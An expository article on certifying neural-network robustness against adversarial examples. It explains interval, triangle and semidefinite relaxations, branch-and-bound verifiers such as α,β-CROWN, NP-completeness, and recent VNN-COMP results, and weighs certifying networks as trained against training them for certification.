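# Should a robustness certificate depend on how the model was trained?

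## What a robustness certificate states, and four ways it can depend on training

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's prediction stays the same for every change in a stated set of changes to its input. Interest in such proofs goes back to the 2013 discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a well-trained model gets them wrong. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the standard illustration, in which an image classifier that correctly labels a panda labels it "gibbon" once an attacker adds faint noise. Defenders proposed fixes and attackers kept breaking them. A proof would end that contest, at least for the inputs it covers, because it also rules out attacks nobody has invented yet.

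The models in question are mostly neural networks. A network that classifies images takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel), passes it through several layers of arithmetic, and outputs a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers the layers multiply by. The weights are fixed after training, and a certificate is a statement about the function they define. Although the same weights define the same function however they were found, researchers disagree about whether a certificate should depend on training, partly because "depends on training" can mean several things.

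### What has to be proved

Every certificate is relative to a threat model, the stated set of changes an attacker may make. The usual choice is a ball around the input x₀:

B(x₀, ε) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The radius ε limits the size of the change, and p selects how to measure it. With p = ∞ the size is the largest change to any single number in the input, with p = 2 it is Euclidean distance, and with p = 1 it is the sum of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common setting is p = ∞ and ε = 2/255, which lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph change by up to two brightness levels out of 255. Even if brightness levels must be whole numbers, the ball holds up to 5³⁰⁷² images, a count with more than two thousand digits. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture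 and all its weights.

A network F is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

This definition does not require the prediction to be correct, so a network that labels every photograph a frog is locally robust everywhere. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) adds correctness to the property by requiring F(x′) to equal the true label, but it is easier to see what training does if robustness and correctness are kept separate.

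Checking local robustness comes down to a minimisation. Write f(x)ᵧ for the score of class y. For the predicted class y and each rival class r, the worst-case margin is

M(y, r) = the minimum of f(x)ᵧ − f(x)ᵣ over all x in the ball.

If every margin is above zero, no input in the ball changes the prediction. Proving this does not require the exact minimum M, because any positive number L that is provably no greater than M is enough. If L is negative, either M is also negative and the network is fragile, or M is positive and L is a poor estimate of it. L alone is not enough to tell which, and much of the dispute about training comes from this ambiguity.

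A verifier is an algorithm C that takes a finished network and an input x and tries to prove local robustness, with C(x) = 1 if it succeeds. It is sound if C(x) = 1 implies that the network is locally robust at x. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may give up. Researchers care most about soundness. In the annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Some verifiers are sound only with a high probability fixed in advance, such as 99.9%, and certificates based on noisy voting usually carry this probabilistic guarantee.

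Over a test set of n inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, certified accuracy is the share that pass both tests:

certified accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ) = 1.

The frog network would score only 10% on ten equally common classes, so robustness without accuracy does not earn a high score on this measure. Mangal and colleagues prove that the measure's expected value is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker who stays within the threat model. They assume that inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within distance ε of an input.

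However, certified accuracy does not measure the network alone, because it also falls when the verifier runs out of time. For the 2026 contest, Kaulen supplied six networks trained to be certified and ran the leading verifier on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One of the CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 reached 66.04% certified accuracy, with 6.58% of the images undecided. A wider version of the same design reached 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If all the undecided images were robust and correctly classified, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy, at 74.61% against 72.62%, so these figures cannot settle which network is more robust.

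Failed attacks do not fill this gap. An attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) moves the input step by step in whatever direction raises the model's error, and it checks only the points along its path. A counterexample can lie elsewhere in the ball. SoundnessBench, one set of problems in the contest, contains counterexamples that its designers planted where PGD has trouble finding them.

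### One function, two sets of weights

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how L can go wrong. Its building block is the ReLU, the commonest non-linear unit in this literature, which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(v) = max(0, v). Take one input, three ReLUs and one output:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.3, for x in [−1, 1].

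Let a positive output mean one class and a negative output the other, so that g is the margin, and let the ball be all inputs within distance 1 of 0. The first two terms always add up to x, as in the running example of *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a two-ReLU network whose output always equals its input. In the third term, x + 1 is never negative within the ball, so the ReLU returns it unchanged and the output is x − (x + 1) + 1.3 = 0.3. The sign never changes within the ball, so the network is locally robust at 0 with radius 1.

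A verifier does not simplify the formula in this way. It works from the weights, neuron by neuron, and replaces the exact set of values the network can take with a relaxation, a simpler and larger set that contains them all. The cheapest relaxation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the layers. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give the rules. If v lies between l and u, a layer that computes Wv + b has values between

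W(l + u)/2 − |W|(u − l)/2 + b and W(l + u)/2 + |W|(u − l)/2 + b,

where |W| is the matrix W with the minus signs removed, and ReLU(v) lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). For g, this puts ReLU(x) in [0, 1], ReLU(−x) in [0, 1] and ReLU(x + 1) in [0, 2]. The lowest total those ranges allow is 0 − 1 − 2 + 1.3 = −1.7, and IBP gives no certificate. No actual input comes anywhere near that total. ReLU(−x) equals 1 only at x = −1, and ReLU(x + 1) equals 2 only at x = 1, but intervals keep no record of the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

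The triangle relaxation keeps some of that record. When the input v of a ReLU can be negative or positive, with l < 0 < u, it replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with the smallest triangle around it:

ReLU(v) ≥ 0, ReLU(v) ≥ v, and ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the whole ball is stable, and needs no relaxation because it acts as a straight line. In g the third ReLU is stable. For the other two, the worst case takes ReLU(x) at its lower limit, max(0, x), and ReLU(−x) at its upper limit, (1 − x)/2. Put these in, and the lower bound at each x is

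max(0, x) − (1 − x)/2 − (x + 1) + 1.3 = |x|/2 − 0.2.

Its minimum is −0.2, at x = 0, which is much better than −1.7 but still does not certify robustness. The bound is loose only because the triangle allows ReLU(−x) to be 0.5 at x = 0, where its true value is 0.

Many practical tools use a simpler version of the triangle that takes less computation and keeps only one straight line below each ReLU. With a line of slope 0 or 1 below ReLU(x), the bound for g is −0.7. With slope ½ it is −0.2, the same as with the full triangle. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, optimises its bounds by gradient ascent, in effect searching for good slopes of this kind.

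To raise the lower bound from −0.2 to the true minimum, the verifier has to divide the problem. Branch and bound splits a verification problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose. Here the verifier can split g at x = 0. On [0, 1] the first ReLU passes x through and the second is off, and on [−1, 0] their roles are reversed. All three ReLUs are stable in each half, so the triangle relaxation is exact and returns 0.3 in both, which completes the proof. Interval bounds also work if the pieces are small enough. For a piece of width w the interval bound on g is 0.3 − w, so repeated halving succeeds at a width of 0.25, with eight pieces where the triangle relaxation needs two. Verifiers often have to choose between many bounds that each take little computation and a few that each take more.

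Now take a second network whose weights are all zero and whose output is the constant 0.3.

| Method | Lower bound for g | Lower bound for the constant network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| One line below each ReLU, slope 0 or 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Triangle | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Triangle, after a split at x = 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two networks compute the same function on [−1, 1], so they are equally robust there, but they have different certificates because their weights differ.

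The same thing happens with networks of realistic size. One family of problems in the 2026 contest comes from ReluSplitter, a program that takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify. It makes stable ReLUs unstable, the reverse of what the split at x = 0 did. If different weights can make a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour, training might also produce weights that make it easier to verify.

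Choosing weights to suit a verifier can't always make its bounds exact. Baader and colleagues call an analysis precise if, for every box of inputs, the computed bounds equal the true range of the function. They prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has a precise triangle analysis, whatever its weights. With interval analysis, this is impossible even for |x|. However, earlier work that they cite shows that any continuous function on a bounded domain has a ReLU network whose interval bounds are as close to the true range as one likes. So weights that suit a verifier exist for practically every function if one tolerates a small error, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

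### What NP-completeness settles

Branch and bound on the ReLUs always finishes in principle. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has at most 2ⁿ combinations, and fixing the state of every ReLU leaves a linear problem. For 300 ReLUs, 2ⁿ has 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method that works for every network is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

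Their proof has two halves. The easy half is that anyone can check a proposed input by running it through the network. For the other half they turn a known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values for a list of variables so that each of many clauses, made of three terms apiece, contains at least one true term. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent a clause:

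y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if any of the terms q₁, q₂, q₃ is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up the clause outputs, and the property asks whether the sum can reach the number of clauses. A few extra ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. Any algorithm that quickly decided such questions for all networks would therefore solve 3-SAT. One of the benchmarks in the 2026 contest consists of this kind of network, built from 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable formulas, so that the organisers know the right answers beforehand.

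In this translation, a solution to the puzzle corresponds to a counterexample, so the two possible verdicts are not equally easy to check. A counterexample is short and anybody can check it. A proof of robustness has to show that no counterexample exists, and no known format keeps such proofs short for every network. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to provide such proofs with their verdicts.

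The theorem implies that, unless P = NP (which few computer scientists expect), no verifier is sound, complete and fast on all ReLU networks. Li and colleagues report a companion result for approximation, that under the same assumption no fast verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius.

The proof concerns the worst case, using networks built by hand to encode logic puzzles, and does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. In the same paper, Katz and colleagues proved properties of a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, and found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. At the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These problems are not a random sample, since the people who propose them often trim them to what tools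 can manage (the contest's vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters), but the results show that verification is often feasible despite the worst case.

The theorem also does not show that training for certification removes the difficulty. Across Kaulen's six networks, all trained for certification, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time. Mangal and colleagues cite NP-completeness when they argue against certifying networks after the fact, but the theorem alone does not support that argument, because it applies to ReLU networks however they were trained. Their practical argument is better. If training shapes the network so that even a loose bound comes out positive, a fast incomplete verifier is enough and the hard problem need not be solved. Whether the benefits of such training outweigh its drawbacks is an empirical question.

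### Four senses of "depends on training"

With these pieces in place it is possible to separate four questions that tend to run together.

First, the statement "No x′ within ε of x changes the prediction of F" is true or false of the function F, regardless of how its weights were obtained. Both networks in the example above are robust at 0 with radius 1, although only one of them is easy to certify. The main qualification is that verifiers can give wrong answers, either because they have bugs or because computers round numbers. The organisers of the 2026 contest counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and one from the winner. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example of a rounding error in a toy network with two scores, t·x and −t·x, for a very small t. The network's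 prediction flips as x passes zero, so it has no robustness there, but rounding led an existing certifier to conclude that the difference between the scores never changes.

Rounding also creates a narrow case in which the truth of a certificate can depend on where the weights came from. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of the arithmetic on the machine they run on, and behave differently in deployment from what the verifier proved. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Such weights do not arise by accident, so the result matters most to someone certifying a network from a supplier they do not trust.

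Training strongly affects coverage, meaning how many inputs the verifier can certify at a given radius. It can change the function so that fewer adversarial examples exist, and it can change the weights in ways that tighten the verifier's bounds without changing the network's behaviour. The worked example isolates the second effect, but in real networks the two occur together. Li and colleagues observe that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify high robustness even for networks that resist attacks well after adversarial training, which is training on the worst perturbed inputs that an attack algorithm finds. Coverage also depends on the radius. Kaulen's standard-width CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, while its counterpart, trained and tested at 8/255, has 35.49%.

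The certificates described so far are about a network F. A certificate can instead be about a new classifier built around F, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that F predicts most often. Such a certificate does not cover F itself. A certificate can also be about the training procedure, and this is the only kind whose statement mentions training. It states that for every training set that differs from the actual one in at most k examples, the resulting network gives the same prediction at x. This guards against an attacker who tampers with the data before the network is trained.

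Finally, certificates differ in what the certifier needs access to. Methods based on intervals, triangles or branch and bound all need the weights. A certificate for the noisy vote needs only the outputs of F. A certificate about the training procedure requires knowledge of the training run, and often control over it. The certifier's access is independent of the attacker's knowledge, so a certificate computed from outputs alone can still hold against an attacker who has every weight.

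Researchers have taken four positions on these questions. Some want to certify verification-agnostic networks, which are trained without regard to the verifier that will check them. They build stronger verifiers, some of which use semidefinite relaxations (tighter than the triangle relaxation, but slower to compute). Others hold, in the words of Mangal and colleagues, that "certification is primarily useful within the certified-training paradigm", so they put a verifier's bounds into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A third group leaves the classifier unchanged, adds random noise to its inputs, and certifies the majority vote by a formula that holds for any classifier. A fourth group extends the proof to the training procedure, so that it covers an attacker who alters a limited number of training examples.

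## The case for certifying networks however they were trained

Often a developer has already trained a network to be accurate, or to resist attacks, and someone now wants to know on which inputs it is robust. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) observed in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that the relaxations of the time were little help in such cases, because their bounds were loose on networks not trained against the same relaxation. They called a network "foreign" if it was trained without regard to the certification procedure, and they designed a relaxation tight enough to certify such networks.

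Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, give three reasons for certifying networks however they were trained. First, if verification places no demands on training, developers can use whatever method gives the most robust network, even if the result is hard to verify. Second, production models come from highly specific training pipelines that are difficult to modify. Third, the specification, meaning the property to be proved, can itself contain a learned network. For example, nobody can write down a formula for "the same face in different lighting", so researchers train a generative network to produce such changes and check whether the classifier's prediction stays the same under all of them.

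The first reason depends on the verifier, since a robust network that no verifier can handle still has no certificate. The second matters most to people outside the developer's team, such as an auditor who receives finished weights. The third reason is the hardest for certified training to address. Someone who trains the classifier for certification still has to verify the generative network attached to it, and training that network for certification too could make it model real lighting less accurately. Mangal and colleagues reply that certifying finished networks is too narrow an aim, but their argument depends on what certified training can offer instead.

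### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues work with the negative of the worst-case margin, which is the largest lead that a rival class can gain over the correct class anywhere in the ball. If an upper bound on that lead is below zero, the network is robust throughout the ball.

The first step is to rewrite the ReLU without its bend. The equation z = ReLU(v) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, and z(z − v) = 0.

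The third condition forces z to equal either 0 or v, and the first two make it the larger of the two. Similarly, an input x between l and u satisfies x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The reformulation is still exact, so the problem is as hard as before.

The second step, called lifting, puts the number 1, the inputs and the neuron values into one vector w and forms the matrix P = wwᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries in w. A term such as z² or zx is now a single entry of P, so all the quadratic conditions become linear in P. The difficulty now lies in requiring P to have the form wwᵀ, which means it must be positive semidefinite (no negative eigenvalues) and have rank one (every row is a multiple of a single row).

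Matrices of rank one do not form a convex set, which makes them hard to optimise over. The third step therefore drops the rank condition and keeps the rest. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which reliable solvers exist. Every true state of the network still satisfies the remaining conditions, so dropping the rank condition cannot lower the maximum, and the bound is sound.

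A small example that Raghunathan and colleagues use shows what this gains over the triangle relaxation. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons,

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and maximise z₁ + z₂. The true maximum is 2, for instance at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Intervals give 4, because each neuron could reach 2 if the other did not matter. The triangle relaxation allows z ≤ (v + 2)/2 for each neuron. The two limits add up to x₁ + 2, so its bound is 3.

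For the semidefinite bound it helps to think geometrically. A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between arrows, so the relaxation replaces each number in the network with an arrow. The number's value is the arrow's projection onto a fixed arrow of length 1. The condition z(z − v) = 0 now makes the arrow for z perpendicular to the arrow for z − v. This puts the tip of z on a sphere that has v as its diameter, and the largest value z can take is

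(value of v + length of v)/2.

For an ordinary number v, the length is |v|, and the formula equals ReLU(v). The relaxation is loose only when an arrow with value v is longer than |v|.

The input condition limits the arrows for x₁ and x₂ to length 1. By the parallelogram law, the squared lengths of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ add up to at most 4, so their lengths add up to at most 2√2. The bound on z₁ + z₂ is therefore (2 + 2√2)/2, or about 2.41. To reach the triangle relaxation's bound of 3, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both need length 2, which the parallelogram law rules out. The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't capture this relation.

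The semidefinite relaxation is not always tighter than the triangle. For a single ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 4, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.8 when the input is 0, while the semidefinite relaxation allows 1. On the three-ReLU network g from the earlier example, both give −0.2, even if the stable ReLU is treated exactly. The semidefinite relaxation has the advantage when many neurons share many inputs. For one layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of +1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear bound on the sum of the neurons is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with probability close to 1, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m and d are equal, the linear bound is therefore larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √d.

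They tested the method on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with p = ∞ and ε = 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. The most important test used an adversarially trained, fully connected network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. A PGD attack succeeded on 9% of 1,000 test images. The semidefinite relaxation certified 82%, so the true error against any attacker at this radius lies between 9% and 18%. The triangle relaxation, solved as a linear program, certified none.

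Two smaller networks had been trained with earlier certified training methods, each with its own bound in the loss. The new relaxation left 20% of images uncertified on each network, while the bounds used in training left 35% and 22%. It was slow, taking about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor. It also relied on a faster method, interval bounds on the hidden neurons, without which it left more than 90% of images uncertified.

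### The convex relaxation barrier and a solver that avoids it

Salman and colleagues (2019) put the many existing linear methods into a common framework and compared them in extensive experiments. According to Dathathri and colleagues, the results showed that relaxations based on linear programming have fundamental limits on how tight they can be, and that tight verification needs a better relaxation. This limit became known as the convex relaxation barrier. The triangle is already the smallest convex region around the graph of a single ReLU, so a method that relaxes one neuron at a time cannot improve on it by solving the resulting problem more carefully.

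Semidefinite relaxations avoid the barrier because they relax all the neurons together, but in 2018 they took too much memory and time to use on any but small networks. For a network with n neurons, standard interior-point solvers work with a matrix of about n² entries. Their memory grows with the square of the number of entries, or n⁴, and their running time grows with n⁶. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that 10,000 neurons would require about 10 petabytes of memory.

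Their solver never stores the matrix. Write each condition on the network as h(x) ≤ 0, where x now lists all the neuron values, and let φ(x) be the rival's lead. Give each condition a price λ ≥ 0 and form

L(x, λ) = φ(x) − the sum of all the terms λh(x).

A true state of the network meets every condition, so L is at least φ there. Maximizing L over all values within the neurons' ranges, including values that no real input produces, therefore gives an upper bound on the lead φ for any nonnegative multipliers.

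L is quadratic in the neuron values. Once these have been rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and y is the list of them with a 1 in front, L can be written as c + ½yᵀMy, where c and the matrix M depend on the prices. Now choose non-negative numbers κᵢ, one for each entry of y, and let diag(κ) be the matrix with those numbers on its diagonal. If diag(κ) − M has no negative eigenvalue, then

yᵀMy ≤ the sum of κᵢyᵢ² ≤ the sum of κᵢ,

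and the lead is at most c plus half that sum. If the matrix does have a negative eigenvalue, subtracting the smallest one from every κᵢ repairs the bound. Every choice of prices therefore gives a valid bound, and the solver can improve them by gradient steps and stop as soon as the bound falls below zero.

The only step that takes much computation is finding the smallest eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm estimates it from matrix-vector products, each of which takes about as much work as a few passes through the network. Memory therefore grows only in proportion to n. Because Lanczos is approximate, Dathathri and colleagues compute the final bound with an exact method, which takes five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for Lanczos.

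They ran the solver on networks trained only on ordinary or adversarial examples, with no loss term to make them easier to verify. Within each dataset, the results below all use the same 500 test images.

| Network and radius | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Certified, semidefinite | Certified, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, ε = 0.1 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
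| MNIST, convolutional, ε = 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional, ε = 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, ε = 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The network in the second row would have appeared to have almost no robustness under a linear verifier, although at least 87.8% of the images were both robust and correctly classified. On another adversarially trained MNIST network, the linear relaxation certified 33.2% of images, an exact search method 34.4%, and the semidefinite solver 79.2%. The attack showed that at most 84.0% could be certified.

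The last two rows show the method's limit. The smaller network has about 200,000 parameters and the larger about 2 million. The larger one is more accurate under attack but has a lower certified accuracy, and the gap between the two measures widens from 13 to 31 percentage points. Dathathri and colleagues saw it widen further on bigger networks. The method could also take three hours to process a single image on a graphics processor (GPU).

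They also tried the solver on a generative network, the kind of component their third reason is about. The network was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which turns a short code into an image of a digit. They tested whether the solver could verify that the image stays close to the original when the code changes slightly. It could do so for half the samples at changes about 50 times as large as interval bounds could handle.

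### How α,β-CROWN combines bounds with branching

The strongest verifiers today get past the barrier another way, by keeping the fast linear bounds and splitting the problem into smaller ones until those bounds are good enough. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, is named after two sets of numbers it tunes during verification.

The base method, CROWN, uses the simplified triangle relaxation, with one line above each unstable ReLU and one below. It substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the input that lies below the margin, and the minimum of a linear function over a ball is easy to compute. In the earlier example,

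g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.3, for x in [−1, 1],

a line of slope α below ReLU(x) gives the linear function (α − ½)x − 0.2, with a minimum of −0.2 − |α − ½|. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent finds the best one, α = ½. In a real network there are thousands of slopes, and the verifier tunes those for the hidden neurons together with those for the output.

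The best slope still leaves the bound at −0.2, so the verifier has to split both unstable ReLUs in g into on and off cases, which gives four branches. In two of them g is the constant 0.3, and the proof is immediate. In the branch where both are on, g becomes x + 0.3. The first ReLU is on only if x ≥ 0 and the second only if x ≤ 0, so the branch contains only the point x = 0, where g is 0.3. But plain bound propagation minimises over the whole ball and returns −0.7, at x = −1. The search could make no further progress because no unstable ReLU is left to split.

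The second set of numbers solves this problem. For the condition x ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βx from the function, with β ≥ 0. This cannot raise the function within the branch, so the bound stays valid. The function is now (1 − β)x + 0.3, and with β = 1 its minimum is 0.3. The remaining branch, with both ReLUs off, works the same way. β is a multiplier on a condition, like λ in the semidefinite solver, and gradient ascent can tune it along with α. The verifier can therefore account for every split without solving a linear program for each branch, and the whole computation suits a GPU.

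In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the tool's developers list several additions. The tool can use cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bound further. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which searches over the on and off states directly. Another extension handles functions other than the ReLU. The 2025 version added a procedure that discards parts of a branch already proved safe, and the developers report that this cut the total running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

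A simple entry in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, suggests how much all this machinery adds. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN with and without tuned slopes, and never branches. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the images that CROWN alone could certify.

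No team in 2026 describes a semidefinite relaxation among its methods, probably because solving one takes too long. The time limits in the main track average about 140 seconds per problem, compared with up to three hours for the semidefinite solver of 2020.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Teams submit tools that run on rented machines of equal cost, and anyone can propose a benchmark, which consists of networks, properties and time limits. In 2025 the organisers ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

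The main track of the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks. Each benchmark was worth up to 100 points, for a maximum of 2,400. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Vibecheck was new that year, and its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It uses much the same combination of linear bounds, tuned slopes and branching on a GPU.

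The benchmark networks were trained in very different ways. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of them, along with the proposers' descriptions of the training.

| Benchmark (2026) | Training | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | No verifier involved | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | No verifier involved | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
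| safeNLP, sentence classification | Adversarial | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial; one network with a small IBP term | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA, image classification | One third standard, one third IBP, one third set-based | 0.6–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | With CROWN bounds | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging Certified Training | With IBP bounds in the loss | not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |

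Set-based training, like IBP training, passes a whole set of inputs through the network and aims to make later verification easier. The CIFAR-100 networks and Kaulen's six were also trained with a verifier's bounds, as were the controllers in another benchmark, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems in that benchmark.

Networks trained for certification look hard to verify in the table because their easy cases are missing, so the table is not a fair comparison of training methods. The CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks exclude images that a CROWN-type verifier could certify quickly, and Kaulen chose many problems that he expected to take a long time or that had already timed out.

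The results do support the claim that verifiers can handle many networks that were trained without regard to verification. ACAS Xu is the clearest case. When researchers first verified these networks, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some problems never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools settled all 186. The results also support the argument about learned specifications. In one benchmark, a generative network produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit and feeds them to a classifier, and the property to be verified is that the classifier labels all of them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 problems.

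A strong verifier gives a definite answer more often, but for a network that wasn't trained to be robust, that answer may well be that the network is fragile. The traffic sign networks are an example. They are binary networks, which store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, and the most accurate one recognises 96% of German signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 problems, and no tool proved robustness in any of them.

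### The distance to commercial models

The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties in 2026, an impressive result for an ordinary network of that size. However, the properties vary widely in difficulty, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems undecided at ε = 1/255.

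These transformers also differ greatly from the ones in commercial products. They have only two or three layers and use an easier-to-verify replacement for layer normalisation, a standard component. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Commercial language models have billions of parameters and produce long texts, for which "the same class everywhere in the ball" has no obvious counterpart.

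The one language benchmark avoids this by verifying only a small part of the system. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proof covers only the classifier, and only for inputs whose 30 numbers each fall within a set range, so a rephrased sentence has no guarantee if the language model gives it numbers outside those ranges.

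The changes that verifiers can prove harmless are sometimes tiny as well. A benchmark on indoor robot vision uses networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, which concern camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. For larger networks, two of the competing tools include a statistical method that scales better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

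Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their method could not handle state-of-the-art models, and suggested using it on smaller ones in safety-critical systems, such as learned controllers on embedded hardware. The competition includes networks of this kind, among them ACAS Xu and three from Collins Aerospace, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, that estimate from sensor readings how long an aircraft component will last. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about the Collins networks in 2026.

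## The case for training a network to be certified

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN takes a network's weights as given. Mangal and colleagues think this gives up the best tool available, control over the weights. They want the designer to train the network to suit the verifier. They object that certificates for conventionally trained networks take too long to compute and cover too few inputs, though they don't dispute that those certificates are true.

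### Speed, coverage and the choice of function

A deployed system can run a verifier on every input, and withhold its answer or call in a person whenever the verifier can't certify the input. This is practical only if the check is very fast. Mangal and colleagues point out that in 2021 the best verifiers could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small, adversarially trained image network. Much faster checks exist, but their bounds are usually too loose to certify a network that wasn't trained for them.

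Verifiers have improved since then, but they still cannot certify adversarially trained networks of moderate size. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a seven-layer convolutional network against PGD attacks in five settings across three image datasets. A branch-and-bound verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten images in any setting, though ten images is a small sample.

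Mangal and colleagues also argued that certified training gave substantially higher certified accuracy wherever a comparison was possible. Their evidence was indirect, since they compared figures from a survey of certified training with figures from the verification competition, which used different networks. *CTBENCH* compares the training methods on one architecture. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best certified training method reached 64.41% certified accuracy, against roughly zero for adversarial training. This supports their claim about certified accuracy, but the adversarially trained network still classified 72.41% of images correctly under attack, so much of the gap may come from the verifier failing to prove robustness that the network has.

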